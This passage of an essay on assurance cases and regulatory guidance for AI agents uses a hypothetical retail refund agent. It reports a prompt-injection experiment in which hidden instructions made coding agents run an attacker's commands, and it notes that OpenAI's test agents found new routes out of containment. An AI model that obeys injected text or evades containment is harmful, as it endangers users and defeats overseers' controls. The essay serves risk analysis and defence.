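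Actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection fall outside this definition, because the agencies count them as instructed. A refund that follows a seller's false note would be a security incident, while the same refund without the note might be a control incident. Staff often won't know which kind of incident they have until they read the run's record, so they need one place to report both. The agencies also define near-misses, which are events that could have led to an incident but didn't. If the agent requests a £540 refund for a £54 kettle and the refund function blocks it, no money moves, but the retailer has learned that its argument depended on that function that day.

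An assurance case also needs conditions for withdrawing the agent, which the retailer should set before it has a stake in the decision. A single unapproved refund above £200 should stop all payments, because it would show that one of the proof's assumptions is false. Statistical claims need a threshold. Suppose the retailer claims 2.5 errors a day, audits 1,000 random decisions a week and withdraws the agent after any week with three or more errors. An agent that meets the claim would fail the audit about once in nine years. One that makes 20 errors a day would last about three weeks on average and make more than 400 errors before it was withdrawn. A larger audit would detect the higher error rate sooner but cost more.

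The retailer can realistically withdraw the agent only if something else can do the work. At five minutes each, 10,000 tickets a day would take staff more than 800 hours, so the retailer probably needs a fixed workflow ready for ordinary tickets. It should also find the cause of the problem before it restarts the agent. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. OpenAI resumed its tests after closing only the routes it knew about, and its agents soon found another.

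### What official bodies ask for

In January 2026, NIST asked for evidence on how to secure agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, and planned to use the responses for voluntary guidelines. The request covered attacks, deliberate backdoors and harm from models that nobody has compromised. Researchers at Princeton University focused on the last of these. They argued that an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts has a security vulnerability, because it enforces the rules inconsistently. Calling this a vulnerability stretches the term, since no patch would remove the problem, but they are right that standard security guidance doesn't fully address such failures.

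Their proposals include minimum reliability scores before an agent enters service, regular retesting, and an incident-reporting system like aviation's. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement across all responses that basic security practices still apply to agents but need adapting.

On 1 May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released guidance specifically for agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, it covers risks from agents' behaviour as well as vulnerabilities. The software vendor TinyFish quotes its advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The guidance also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to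 the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The retailer could follow this advice by limiting the agent to refunds of up to £20 at first and raising the limit later.

Financial regulators are concerned mainly with agents that move money. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. In the UK, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four regulators, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms must work out which of an agent's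 activities need authorisation and consider how resilient their systems are.

Guidance on attacks is more developed than guidance on ordinary mistakes. In November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still lacks standard ways to measure agents' reliability when no attacker is involved. National guidance already draws on ETSI's standard, including NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (2026) for Irish public bodies, but the standard sets no acceptable error rate and acknowledges that AI systems will retain a higher level of risk even with controls in place. A retailer that follows the standard fully must still decide for itself whether 20 wrong refunds a day are too many.

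### Can agents do safety-critical work?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts that agents can ever be suitable for safety-critical or national security work. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to check third-party code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the material made the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite existing safeguards.

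They argue that no change to current models can fix this, because the models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Limiting an agent's autonomy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, and people under time pressure may approve whatever the agent proposes. They therefore advise against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including remote services. Taken literally, this advice could rule out the refund agent, which reads customers' messages and can reach a payment service.

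Rabanser and colleagues think requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews. For unattended work in critical infrastructure, the Princeton response applies the team's threshold of 99.9% to 99.999%, which no current agent comes close to meeting. Both groups would therefore not let today's agents run a power grid unattended.

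They disagree more about human review, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as a backstop. The Frontier Model Forum shares some of AI Now's concern and warns that approval requests people click through can create an illusion of oversight. An assurance case can address this with evidence by treating the supervisor as another layer with a catch rate, which the retailer can measure by having others grade the proposals she approved.

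A high success rate would not resolve AI Now's main objection, because Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability under ordinary variation and leave out attacks. An agent that succeeds in 99.999% of ordinary cases could still fail every time an attacker uses the right text. AI Now's experiment shows that an attack works but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed against a well-confined agent.

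AI Now's objection is most convincing for agents whose possible harm nobody can bound, such as one that can run any command on a hospital's servers. The assurance case for such an agent would depend on the model resisting every attack, and no available evidence supports that claim. The objection is weaker where ordinary code bounds the harm, as it does for the refund agent. "Ever" is also stronger than the experiment can support, because the argument is about the current design of language models.

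The same reasoning could allow an agent a limited role in dangerous work. A chemical plant could let an agent adjust a reactor's temperature if a conventional interlock, which the agent can't alter, cuts the heating at a fixed limit. The claim that the reactor won't overheat would then rest on the interlock, whatever the agent outputs. But the interlock can fail. If the agent pushes the temperature to the limit every day, where human operators did so once a year, the interlock has 365 times as many chances to fail. The assurance case would therefore still need statistical evidence of how often the agent reaches the limit.
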